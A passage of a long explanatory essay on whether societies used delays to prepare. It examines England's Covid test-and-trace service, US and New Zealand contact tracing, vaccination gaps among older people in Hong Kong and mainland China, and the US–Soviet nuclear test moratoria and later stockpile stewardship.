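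That is about eight extra infections for every case that went missing. This is possible because infections multiply. If each missed case infected 0.6 more people than it otherwise would have, and each of those people infected 1.2 others every six days, the total would be nearly eight after six weeks. But testing found fewer than half of all infections, so the true number per missed case would have to be about twice as high, which seems a lot for a delay of a week or less.

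The error might have done harm in other ways. It made official case counts too low, so people and officials in the worst-affected areas might have been less careful for a few days. When the missing cases arrived all at once, they might also have slowed tracing for everyone else. Areas that lost many cases might also have had faster-growing outbreaks in ways the economists could not fully adjust for. The study is good evidence that prompt tracing prevented infections, but its totals are much less certain.

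Pagel argued that if such a flawed system had that much impact, a better one might have prevented the second and third lockdowns. This is possible, but the study measured the effect of tracing cases that the system had found. It provides no direct evidence on how many more cases a better system would have found, or whether the contacts of those extra cases would have isolated.

The programme's total budget was £37 billion, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) noted. That covered two years, and most of it was for testing. In the first year the service spent about £13.5 billion of a £22 billion budget. In March 2021 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise public spending, found no clear evidence that the service had reduced infections enough to justify its cost.

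### Whether the summer was wasted

Pagel thought the country had "squandered the opportunity" of low infections in June and July. Much of this criticism concerns the service's design. The government hired private companies to run national call centres instead of building up local councils' existing public health teams. Those teams knew their areas and could knock on doors when nobody answered the phone. Tracing improved as the service worked more closely with them, and the NAO and several committees of MPs thought this cooperation should have started much earlier.

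The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio, the report's main findings were that the UK was unprepared to deliver a test, trace and isolate system and that people asked to isolate got too little financial and practical support. The report recommends a single system for the whole UK, with reliable payments for people who isolate and local plans for supporting them.

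The Association of Directors of Public Health, whose members lead public health work in local areas, welcomed the idea of a UK-wide system, but only if local government helps to design it and everyone's role is clear from the start (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). The directors also wanted data down to postcode level, because poor access to up-to-date figures in 2020 had made it hard for them to see what was working.

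Bereaved families in Wales were less satisfied with the inquiry. They had hoped it would explain why Wales did not introduce routine testing of people without symptoms in care homes until 16 May 2020, later than the rest of the UK. The Welsh government had blamed a lack of scientific evidence. McNicholls Vale (2026), in *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”*, quoted the families' view that the inquiry instead pointed to a lack of resources and preparedness but did not examine the consequences. If that is right, a lack of capacity delayed testing in care homes, and more time to study the virus would not have been enough.

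In the government's defence, it built a very large service from almost nothing within a few months. The inequality from the ten-week example supports this defence. Suppose that Britain had about 12 weeks between having a test in January and the peak of an unchecked epidemic, and that the lockdown delayed most of the danger by another 20 weeks. The threshold is then 12/32, or 37.5%, so the country would have been better prepared in September even if it had worked at only 40% of its earlier pace. In fact it worked much faster. By that test the delay helped a great deal, but the system was still too weak to stop a second wave.

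Perhaps no tracing system could have stopped the growth in infections that autumn. Official estimates in late September put R between 1.2 and 1.5, so the country needed to prevent a further 17 to 33% of infections to stop it. An excellent service might have managed this early in September, but it would have been much harder in late October, when there were tens of thousands of new infections a day. South Korea and Japan avoided long national lockdowns, and by May 2023 each had recorded about a fifth as many deaths per person as the UK. But they also took other precautions, so the comparison cannot show what better tracing alone would have done for Britain.

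The missing pieces also differed in how much time they needed. Rapid home tests were partly serial work, because scientists had to check and trial them before anyone could rely on them. A large trial began in Liverpool in November 2020, and the whole population could get the tests from April 2021. It would have been difficult to have them ready by September at any price. Officials could equip several laboratories at once, but each needed machines, chemicals and trained staff that every country wanted.

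Paying people to stay at home required money and a decision, and other countries were already doing it. England had four months of low or falling infections before it offered a payment, and then most applicants did not get one. This is the clearest example of bought time going unused, because a longer delay would not have made it any easier to pay people.

Until March 2021, England told contacts of infected people to take a test only if they developed symptoms. It then tested almost a million contacts without symptoms and found about 214,000 infections. Germany, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had tested close contacts since early 2020. SAGE had thought there was too little evidence for England to do the same, and its advisers had also worried about using up scarce tests. The shortage of laboratory capacity may have kept England from gathering evidence that would have supported expanding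 it.

The delay was useful for more than tracing. British doctors tested existing drugs on patients from the first wave and showed by June that a cheap steroid reduced deaths among the most severely ill. Vaccine trials need some participants to be exposed to the virus, and Britain had so few infections over the summer that the Oxford team also relied on volunteers in Brazil and South Africa. Hallett called the start of vaccination in December "a remarkable achievement". Scientists around the world were working on vaccines anyway, so lockdown in Britain probably did little to speed them up, but it left more people alive and uninfected to benefit when the vaccines arrived.

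### The United States

American states also used their lockdowns to build up tracing, but they hired far too slowly. In April 2020 researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated that the country needed about 100,000 more contact tracers, at a cost of $3.6 billion. That is about 30 for every 100,000 people. England's service began with 50% more tracers per person than that.

National Public Radio surveyed state health departments and counted about 11,000 tracers in late April, 37,000 in mid-June, 41,000 at the end of July and 53,000 in October. Hiring was slowest when delay could do the most damage, because reported infections roughly tripled between early June and late July, from about 20,000 a day to more than 60,000, while the number of tracers grew by about a tenth.

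One reason was that nobody was in charge of hiring nationwide. The federal government left tracing to the states, and many of them left it to counties. State and local health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession, so they had few experienced staff to train new hires. Congress provided $11 billion for states and local governments in April, but this had to cover testing as well as tracing. The money was also temporary, which made it difficult to create permanent posts. When infections fell in May, hiring thousands of people may have looked less urgent than reopening businesses, although that was the best time to do it.

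However, England's experience suggests that hiring 100,000 tracers on time would not have been enough. Federal researchers studied 14 American health departments between June and October and found that two-thirds of people with COVID-19 either could not be reached or named no contacts. Tracers spoke to an average of 0.7 contacts per case. More staff could have made those calls sooner, but many people did not trust the caller or could not afford to stay at home.

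## Keeping the virus out: New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China

Britain's first lockdown delayed the danger by a few months, whereas New Zealand and Hong Kong kept COVID-19 from spreading widely for about two years, and mainland China did so for nearly three. All three pursued *elimination*, which meant quarantining travellers at the border and containing each outbreak until no cases remained in the community. This gave them time to vaccinate people before most were exposed to the virus. When it did spread widely, virtually all New Zealanders over 80 had received two doses, but only about a fifth of people that age in Hong Kong had.

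Critics of buying time argue that people who feel safer prepare less. New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China all slowed the virus, so if success alone stopped people from preparing, all three should have ended up unprepared.

### New Zealand's tracing system

New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March 2020. Two weeks later its Ministry of Health asked Ayesha Verrall, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Otago, to audit its contact tracing. The Office of the Minister of Health's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Action Plan* (2020) includes the audit and the government's response.

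Verrall found that the country's 12 regional public health units had at times fallen behind in March, when there were fewer than 100 new cases a day nationwide. The ministry had set up a call centre to help, but in early April the centre took an average of 2.3 days to tell a contact to isolate after getting the name from a unit. Callers could easily reach only 60% of contacts by phone.

Verrall recommended expanding the units' capacity three- to fourfold and planning for up to 1,000 cases a day. The aim was to avoid repeated lockdowns, because Verrall thought a prepared system could control even a large outbreak without one. Ministers asked for $55 million to carry out the recommendations. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported that they also considered the audit when they extended the strictest lockdown by five days. Better tracing was therefore one of the conditions for leaving lockdown.

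| Date | New cases a day that the units could handle |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Fewer than 100 |
| April 2020 | 185 |
| Mid-July 2020 | 289 |
| December 2020 | 350, or 500 with a few days' notice |

By July the units had therefore roughly tripled their capacity, as Verrall had advised. The ministry planned to add central capacity for another 500 cases a day, which would have brought the total to 1,000. Relative to population, that is about what the British prime minister promised for England. The units' own capacity of 350 cases a day was less than half of that total.

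Nobody had tested these estimates. In July the Contact Tracing Assurance Committee (2020), which the government had appointed to check on progress, reported that the ministry had largely carried out Verrall's recommendations. But the committee said it could not judge whether the system would work in practice without a stress test. In a mild example of learning by exposure, elimination had removed the ordinary way of finding out whether tracing worked, because there were no cases in the community to practise on. The committee therefore suggested staging an artificial outbreak.

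In early May, consultants recommended planning for different scenarios. The ministry scheduled stress tests for July and August but had not run any when the virus returned on 11 August. In November it put off a full test again, until early 2021, because tracing teams were busy with several small outbreaks.

### The outbreak in Auckland

Officials started planning for a second outbreak in mid-May. But according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response*, many people, including public servants, did not seem to regard one as an immediate concern. In June the government switched its public campaign from fighting the virus to economic recovery, then switched back when cases appeared among travellers.

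On 6 August senior officials held a large meeting about complacency. The minutes record their worry that many people wrongly assumed the country was safe. Four days later, Cabinet approved a structure for managing a new outbreak. The next day, the ministry announced four cases in Auckland, the first in the community for 102 days.

This is unusually direct evidence of low perceived risk, because officials recorded the problem before the outbreak. But the Auditor-General also described other causes. Some senior officials had worked every day for up to 18 weeks and were exhausted. Agencies had lent so many staff to the border and to quarantine hotels that they struggled to do their normal work, let alone plan for another outbreak. The Contact Tracing Assurance Committee had also warned that some of the people it was counting on to trace contacts were working in quarantine facilities.

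The outbreak grew to 179 cases, and three people died. According to the Ministry of Health's *Contact tracing indicator reporting update* (2020), in the first 11 days 63% of contacts were in isolation within 48 hours of the ministry learning of a case, against a target of 80%. That share rose to 69% the following week and 81% the week after.

The more important measure is how soon contacts are isolated after the infected person falls ill. The target was to isolate 80% of contacts within four days, but tracers managed only 24% and 14% in the first two periods. Researchers who later studied the whole outbreak put the figure at 41%, according to Scimex's *NZ contact tracing gaps went unreported in 2020*. They also found that tracers reached Pacific people, who made up most of the cases, significantly later than others.

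Most of the delay came before contact tracing began. Tracers got at least 85% of contacts into isolation within a day of identifying them. But only about half of infected people in the first period, and about a fifth in the second, took a test within two days of falling ill. More tracers would not have sped up testing much, but people might have tested sooner if they had still taken a cough seriously.

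Tracing did not prevent another lockdown in Auckland, which lasted two and a half weeks and was followed by weeks of milder restrictions. Tracing and the restrictions together eliminated the virus again, and by 8 October the whole country was back at the lowest alert level. England, which had a much larger tracing service, entered its second national lockdown a month later.

In *Second rapid review of the COVID-19 all-of-government response*, Kitteridge, Valins and colleagues (2020) called the overall response "an outstanding success by any measure" but named preparation and planning as the greatest opportunity for improvement. David Seymour, an opposition party leader, was harsher, telling the NZ Herald (2021) that the government had failed to use the 102 days "to mend the roof while the sun was shining".

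In the Office of the Minister for COVID-19 Response's *Progress against the review of surveillance, testing and contact tracing* (2021), ministers accepted a reviewer's finding that Auckland's experience was inconsistent with the units' stated national capacity of 1,000 cases a day. They argued that lockdowns made that many cases unlikely. That was a reasonable forecast, but Verrall had wanted the capacity partly so that the country could avoid lockdowns.

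Contact tracing was still a problem a year later. The NZ Herald reported that tracing was under strain at no more than 75 cases a day after the more infectious Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021. In the first nine weeks of the outbreak, tracers isolated 48% of the closest contacts within four days of exposure.

### What the Royal Commission said

The first of two phases of New Zealand's official inquiry, a Royal Commission, ended in November 2024 with 39 recommendations, which scientists discussed in the Science Media Centre's *Learning from NZ's response to Covid-19*. The commissioners concluded that elimination had worked, but that the country had been underprepared and officials had planned too little for what would follow elimination.

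The second phase of the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, which ended in March 2026, examined decisions made between February 2021 and October 2022. It found that the government's decisions were considered and appropriate but its response lagged in parts, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced* (Hunt, 2026). In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the commission recommended clearer pandemic laws and more investment in data and modelling, so that governments can examine the effects of key decisions in more detail.

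Some of the larger work remains undone. On the day of the second report, public health experts writing for PHCC, a research communication centre, were still calling for preparations to close the border rapidly, a possible national centre for disease control and a pandemic agreement with Australia.

### How New Zealand vaccinated in time

New Zealand's vaccination programme also started late. People over 65 could get a dose from about May 2021, but the general adult rollout began only on 28 July, with people aged 60 to 64. When Delta arrived three weeks later, about a fifth of the population had received two doses. Limited vaccine deliveries contributed to the delay, as did the government's decision to let countries with worse outbreaks go first. That decision was easier to make because New Zealand had almost no cases.

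The government responded to Delta with another national lockdown, and Auckland stayed under restrictions for more than 15 weeks. These measures did not eliminate the virus this time, but they kept infections low until most people had been vaccinated. By early December, more than 85% of those aged 12 and over had received two doses. New Zealand therefore did much of its most important preparation in the last few months of a two-year delay, when the virus was already in the country.

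Not everyone benefited equally. At the peak of the Delta wave in November, 77% of eligible Māori had received a first vaccine dose, compared with 94% of people who were neither Māori nor Pacific, according to *An innovative Indigenous-led model for integrated COVID-19 case management in Auckland*. Because Māori are younger on average, many had become eligible later.

The even more infectious Omicron variant spread widely in February and March 2022. By then New Zealand had vaccinated almost all of its oldest people and given many of them a booster. By the end of May it had recorded roughly a fifth as many deaths per person as Hong Kong, where Omicron had spread at about the same time.

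### Hong Kong

Hong Kong, a city of 7.4 million people, recorded only about 12,600 cases and 213 deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. It began vaccinating in February 2021 and soon had more doses than people wanted. In early January 2022, Omicron escaped from a quarantine hotel. By 21 March, under 11 weeks later, the city had reported more than a million cases and 5,906 deaths, or about 800 deaths per million people.

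Hong Kong's vaccine coverage was lowest among the older people most at risk in such a wave. As the wave began, 64% of eligible people had two doses and 5% had a booster, according to CIDRAP's *Study sheds light on death spike in Hong Kong COVID-19 surge*. But *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reported that only 49% of people aged 60 and over had two doses, and that coverage declined with age, to about 20% among people over 80.

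In early March, only 15% of elderly residents of Hong Kong's care homes were fully vaccinated, compared with 45% of other older people, according to Bloomberg's *Hong Kong’s Nursing Homes Are Unvaccinated Hotbeds Of Covid* (2022). Singapore had vaccinated about 95% of its older residents. Most of those who died in Hong Kong were elderly, and 91% of those who had died by late February had not received two doses, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

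If two doses cut the risk of death by 90%, giving them to everyone in that 91% would have reduced total deaths by about 80%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some of those who died had already had one dose and many were very frail. Still, the city could have prevented most of these deaths with doses it already had.

Low perceived risk is an obvious explanation for why so few older people got vaccinated. By the end of 2021, about one resident in 600 had tested positive in two years. If an unvaccinated 85-year-old who catches the virus has a 10% chance of dying, and the chance of catching it in the coming year is 1 in 1,000, the risk of death is 1 in 10,000. Even a small fear of side effects can outweigh that. If the same person expects a large wave, with a 50% chance of infection, the risk is 1 in 20, or 500 times as high. So waiting was not obviously foolish for anyone who believed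 the government would keep the virus out.

People could not safely wait until the wave came to get vaccinated. The two doses had to be three or four weeks apart, and the second took a week or two to have its full effect. Cases in Hong Kong rose from a few hundred a day in early February to their peak on 4 March, so an older person who booked a first dose when the danger became obvious would not have been fully protected in time.

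Vaccination sped up in response to the danger. According to ScienceUpFirst (2022), a Canadian pro-vaccination campaign, 37% of people over 80 had two doses by about March. Coverage in this group therefore rose by about 2 percentage points a month in the ten months before the wave and by nearly 6 points a month during it.

Perceived risk was one of several causes of low vaccination in Hong Kong. Officials at first told people with poorly controlled chronic illnesses to see a doctor before getting vaccinated, and many doctors advised frail patients to wait. News reports of deaths shortly after vaccination made people more afraid, although doctors seldom found the vaccine responsible. Care home staff often waited for relatives to consent, and many relatives feared side effects. Trust in the government was also low after the 2019 protests and the crackdown that followed.

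It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Medical caution and low perceived risk reinforced each other, because doctors had more reason to recommend waiting when they didn't expect a patient to be exposed to the virus soon. The care-home figure also suggests that individual complacency was not the only cause. Residents depended on staff and relatives to arrange a dose, so the government could have raised coverage a great deal by sending in vaccination teams earlier.

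Experts had warned about low vaccination among Hong Kong's elderly for nearly a year. The government only began requiring vaccination to enter restaurants and many other places in late February 2022. In July, Chan (2022) wrote in *Hong Kong May Not Be Ready for Another COVID-19 Surge* that coverage among older people was better but "still far from optimal".

### Mainland China

China had another nine months to learn from Hong Kong. It kept its "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine until 7 December 2022, when the government dropped most of the rules almost at once. In late November, about 66% of people over 80 had completed their first course of vaccination and 40% had received a booster, according to official figures. Boosters mattered more in China than in many countries because two doses of its vaccines protected older people less well.

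The government knew about the gap, and on 29 November it announced a campaign to give at least one dose to 90% of people over 80 by the end of January. It lifted the restrictions eight days later, in winter, with about two months of the campaign left.

China's hospitals were also short of intensive-care capacity. In November officials said that the country had fewer than four intensive-care beds per 100,000 people, and by 9 December they were reporting about ten. Hospitals can convert ordinary beds quickly but cannot train intensive-care nurses in a few weeks, so the real increase in care was probably much smaller than the increase in beds.

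In May 2022 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai modelled an Omicron wave in China without strict controls and predicted about 1.55 million deaths within six months, with demand for intensive care peaking at nearly 16 times capacity. Most of the deaths would be among unvaccinated people over 60, and the team found that vaccinating them and supplying antiviral drugs widely would prevent most of these deaths. In late November the analytics company Airfinity predicted between 1.3 and 2.1 million deaths if China lifted its controls.

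Nobody knows exactly how many people died in China. For weeks, officials counted only deaths from respiratory failure as COVID-19 deaths. The government then announced about 60,000 hospital deaths, a little more than 9% of them from respiratory failure (Fortune, 2023). The official total reached nearly 82,000 by mid-February, but it left out people who died at home, and independent estimates are many times higher.

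| Estimated deaths | Who and when | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 917,000 (range 425,000 to 1.45 million) | City residents, December and January | Obituaries of members of an engineering academy |
| 1.41 million | Whole country, 35 days | Household testing combined with assumed death rates |
| 1.87 million | Whole country, two months | University obituaries and internet searches |

The lowest of these estimates covers only cities and comes from a small group of elderly, mostly male engineers. Each age group was so small that, for those aged 80 to 84, the data are compatible with no excess deaths. The middle estimate, described by CIDRAP, starts from much better data because officials regularly tested a panel of 420,000 people. It implies that about 90% of the population caught the virus. But the researchers had to use fatality rates and vaccine effectiveness from other studies to estimate how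 many of those infected died.

Researchers produced the highest estimate by using obituaries from three universities to measure how sharply deaths rose, and internet searches to extend the result to the rest of the country, according to Scimex's *When China's zero COVID-19 policy ended death rates may have spiked*. A reader of the original paper, *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023), objected that campus outbreaks can be much more explosive than outbreaks in a whole population. The obituaries showed a far bigger spike than the searches did, so this estimate may well be too high.

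A systematic review found four national estimates of deaths, ranging from 710,000 to 1.87 million. It also found two studies based on death records from parts of Shanghai, where deaths rose to more than two and a half times their normal level. The national range is about 500 to 1,300 deaths per million people, so China's exit was probably about as deadly as Hong Kong's wave. The Fudan forecast was within that range, though it assumed somewhat different conditions.

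Even so, the delay saved a great many lives. SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports another estimate by economists, based on death notices of prominent people. By that estimate, India's death rate over the whole pandemic was 42 to 162% higher than China's. In early 2020 China would have met the virus with no vaccines, so even partial vaccination was a large improvement. But China could have had far fewer deaths if it had spent part of 2022 vaccinating old people.

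### Did success remove the reason to prepare?

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that people prepare faster when they can see the danger. New Zealanders stopped worrying in the winter of 2020, then rushed to get vaccinated once Delta arrived. Older people in Hong Kong also rushed to get vaccinated, but for many of them it was too late.

But New Zealand was at least as successful as Hong Kong at keeping the virus out, and it still vaccinated nearly all of its old people before the virus spread widely. Singapore is a second counterexample, with few deaths before it reopened and very high vaccination coverage among the elderly. Success may weaken the motive to prepare, but governments can evidently make up for it.

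One important difference was what people expected to happen next. On 12 August 2021, five days before the Delta lockdown, New Zealand's government announced that it would reopen the border in stages from early 2022, once everyone had had a chance to get vaccinated. In October it promised to replace lockdowns with milder rules when 90% of eligible people in every health district had two doses. People now knew they would probably be exposed to the virus, which gave someone like the 85-year-old in the earlier example more reason to get vaccinated. They could also help end restrictions sooner by getting vaccinated.

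Hong Kong's government instead wanted to restore quarantine-free travel with the mainland, which required having no local cases. Stricter quarantine might have helped achieve that, but vaccinating another 100,000 old people would have done little. Mainland China had no public plan for reopening until it reopened. Neither government made ending its restrictions conditional on the preparation people would need afterwards.

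The 90% target accounts for only part of New Zealand's vaccination coverage. About 86% of eligible people had already received a first dose when the government announced it. Fear of Delta and the wish to leave lockdown probably did more to raise coverage. The government also required vaccination for workers in health, education and many other jobs, and later for entry to restaurants and events. It brought in the milder rules in early December without waiting for several districts that were still below 90%. The target may have had the most effect on the reluctant last tenth, but the mandates arrived at about the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

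New Zealand was also lucky that Delta arrived before Omicron. Delta was dangerous enough to frighten people, but restrictions could still hold it back for months while they got vaccinated. If Omicron had arrived in August 2021, when only a fifth of the population had two doses, the country might have had a wave more like Hong Kong's.

Low perceived risk is a weaker explanation for mainland China than for New Zealand or Hong Kong. China's leaders defended zero-COVID by pointing to how many people would die without it. They spent heavily during 2022, but mostly on extending that policy, including putting testing booths within a 15-minute walk of people in large cities. The early vaccination drive had also favoured working-age adults, who were the most likely to be exposed to the virus and spread it. That made sense for preventing outbreaks, but not for limiting deaths once an outbreak could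 no longer be stopped.

Officials may also have found it awkward to prepare openly for the failure of a policy that the leadership presented as a triumph. This is harder to document than complacency, but it would explain why a government that feared the virus still left a third of its oldest people without a full course of vaccine. If so, officials needed permission to plan for the end of zero-COVID while it was still in force, as well as warnings that the danger was real.

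## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958–1961 and since 1992

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and resumed in September 1961. The United States stopped again in September 1992 and has not set off a nuclear explosion since. Each pause was a *moratorium*, an agreed or declared temporary halt. American officials let much of their ability to test decline during the first moratorium, but during the second they have spent billions of dollars a year on ways to maintain the weapons without exploding any.

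A halt to testing slows the development of new weapons, because designers can't be confident in a novel design until they have tested it. During the halts, US officials also needed a way to verify a permanent ban, the means to resume testing quickly if Moscow did, and grounds for trusting the weapons they already had. In the first halt, these preparations competed for the same money, staff and even tunnels.

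### A one-year pause to negotiate

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. People around the world feared the radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same.

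That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The next day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban. All three hurried through some last tests, and the Soviet Union continued testing until 3 November.

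Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of 1959, then declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. Neither side tested for another 20 months, although the halt now had no treaty, end date or inspectors. France, which had never joined, tested four bombs in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961.

### The argument over inspections

Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, but underground ones could look like earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded such visits as spying. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

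Early research made agreement harder. In January 1959 American officials released data from their last underground tests, which suggested that the Geneva network would work only down to about 20 kilotons. The same month Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, announced a theory of *decoupling*. Latter calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would produce only about 1/300 of the expected seismic signal. Burr and Montford note that the new American information made tests seem harder to tell from earthquakes than they were, but it stalled the talks for much of 1959.

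The two sides came closest in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, which they would halt temporarily. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the summit at which leaders might have settled both collapsed. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year, and later 12. The Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three again. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

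In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban to Khrushchev in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in September 1961, pointing out that existing instruments could monitor it. So the treaty they signed did not require the years of work on underground detection. The governments had lacked political agreement, which became easier to reach after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides.

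### Project Vela and the tunnels in Nevada

The work on detection still produced a great deal. According to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the Defense Department began a research programme in September 1959, after a panel of scientists recommended one. It became Project Vela. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Hotel with satellites to detect explosions in space, and Vela Sierra with ground instruments to monitor the upper atmosphere. Spending on Vela Uniform rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to about $66 million in the next.

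The programme paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs, and the United States launched the first Vela satellites a week after the 1963 treaty came into force. Much of this work had to be done in sequence, because engineers had to measure natural background radiation in space before they could design satellites to ignore it. Without the test-ban talks, the United States would still have wanted to spy on Soviet tests, but it probably would not have spent nearly as much on telling small explosions from earthquakes.

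However, the halt also limited what Vela's scientists could learn. To calibrate their instruments, they needed nuclear explosions of known size, and Soviet negotiators wanted to examine the devices first to make sure nobody was testing a weapon. Conventional explosives in a Louisiana salt mine supported Latter's theory, but scientists did not check it with a nuclear explosion until 1966. The cavity reduced the signal about 70-fold, a large effect but much smaller than the 300-fold reduction Latter had predicted.

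Vela also took resources from the people who were supposed to be ready to resume testing. The fullest account of their work is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985). William Ogle, a scientist who helped run the American tests, died before finishing the book, and four colleagues completed it. All five thought the country should have stayed readier, so their judgements call for some caution, but the book draws on official records and more than 70 interviews.

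When the halt began, planners intended to be able to resume testing within about 90 days in Nevada and nine months in the Pacific. By the spring of 1959 senior officials had decided that the United States would probably never test in the atmosphere again. In August they disbanded the scientific group that had run the Pacific tests for over ten years. Livermore was one of the two laboratories that designed weapons, and in May 1960 they diverted its readiness money to Vela Uniform, which also needed its tunnels in Nevada. Harold Brown, then a senior scientist at Livermore, warned that this could add as much as six months to the 40 to 50 days the laboratory had needed to resume testing.

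Livermore asked for about $900,000 to get four tests ready again. In November the official responsible for the Nevada site warned Washington that the country was losing its ability to resume testing quickly, and got no immediate reply.

The diversion still had some benefit. By August 1961 crews at the Nevada site had built eight or ten places fit for a full-scale explosion, whether for readiness, Vela or research on weapons effects. Officials planning a return to testing counted Vela's work as part of their readiness. Scientists could use the same tunnels to help verify a ban, or the laboratories could use them for tests if there was none.

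The laboratories kept many of their experienced people by giving them other work, including nuclear rockets and plans to dig canals with explosions. Ogle worked on the rockets. Designers used the time to study old data. *Los Alamos Science* (1983), the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's magazine, reported substantial progress in mathematical modelling during this period. But Time's *The Atom* described the halt as frustrating for weapons specialists, some of whom drifted into other fields.

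### The Soviet tests of 1961

In early August 1961 a panel of scientists told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly but that they had no evidence either way. The panel saw no urgent technical need for the United States to resume testing. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including 14 of more than a megaton. The largest, at about 50 megatons, was the most powerful bomb ever exploded.

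Kennedy said in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly "for many months". The size of the series makes that plausible. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers, recalled in a memoir that Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July, only seven weeks before the first explosion, that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov objected and Khrushchev overruled him. But the laboratories had presumably been working on new designs throughout the halt, so Soviet designers were preparing for the talks to fail while their government negotiated. This doesn't prove that the government negotiated in bad faith from the start, since American laboratories were designing weapons too.

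American crews carried out an underground test on 15 September, only two weeks after the first Soviet test. Ogle's colleagues attributed this speed more to luck than to planning, because rockets and other projects happened to have kept the right people together. Later tests were harder because officials had put off drilling new holes and buying cable over the summer, fearing that news of the preparations would leak during the talks. A government that could keep such work secret had a clear advantage.

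Atmospheric testing took almost eight months to resume because staff had to rebuild the Pacific organisation, find a new island base and fit out aircraft. The tests began in April 1962.

The halt probably delayed the arms race by less than its 34 months. At the average rate of 1953 to 1958, the three countries would have carried out about 160 tests between November 1958 and the end of 1962. Burr and Montford report that the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone. This comparison makes the halt look less effective than it was, because testing had been speeding up beforehand and the earlier average leaves out underground tests. But the two sides evidently made up for many of the tests they had put off.

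### The safeguards of 1963

In the March 1962 address, Kennedy rejected another halt without inspections. He said the government had examined proposals to stay ready to test throughout a halt and found this impossible, because top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He also said that the data from 1958 had been analysed repeatedly and could "tell us no more". By his account, American designers would have learned little from a longer halt.

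The following year the country's military leaders nevertheless asked for readiness as part of their price for supporting the treaty. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, they said their most serious reservation was "the fear of a euphoria in the West" that would weaken its defences. This is the objection that relief reduces effort, and the Joint Chiefs wanted the government to commit to four *safeguards* against it:

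1. A large, continuing programme of underground tests.
2. Modern laboratories with research programmes that would attract and keep good scientists.
3. The facilities and resources to resume atmospheric testing promptly.
4. Better monitoring of other countries' tests.

The Kennedy administration accepted the safeguards, and the Senate ratified the treaty. For the third safeguard, the Air Force modified some bombers to drop test weapons and other aircraft to measure the explosions, and laboratory staff joined its crews for realistic exercises. But as atmospheric tests seemed increasingly unlikely, money went to other programmes and experienced people retired. By 1975 the Air Force had withdrawn its support and President Ford had removed the word "promptly" from the commitment.

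The safeguards for the laboratories and underground testing lasted much longer, because they gave scientists experiments to do right away. This fits what Kennedy had said about keeping people on standby. Preparation can also wear out, which the ten-week example left out. Suppose people complete 5 units of preparation a week and a tenth of their total wears out each week. The total can never rise above 50 units, because at that point they lose 5 units a week too. If the rate of work then halves, the total falls towards 25, however long the delay lasts.

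The safeguards also made the treaty less effective at slowing weapons development. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The laboratories stayed healthy largely because the treaty allowed most of the work that a full ban would have stopped.

### Replacing tests after 1992

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States held its last in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, to be followed by a few more tests and then a ban from late 1996. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and never held those tests. That November, Congress told the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, to create the programme that became Stockpile Stewardship, which would maintain the weapons without testing.

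Most of the weapons work in two stages. In the first, called the primary, conventional explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, the *pit*, and start a nuclear explosion. If the primary releases enough energy, it ignites a larger secondary stage. The scientists' main problem is to show that an ageing primary will still release enough energy.

Each year, scientists take apart a sample of weapons to look for corrosion, cracks and other changes, then examine how such changes affect an implosion. At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock-ups as explosives crush them. Since 1997, scientists in Nevada have carried out *subcritical* experiments, which use real plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

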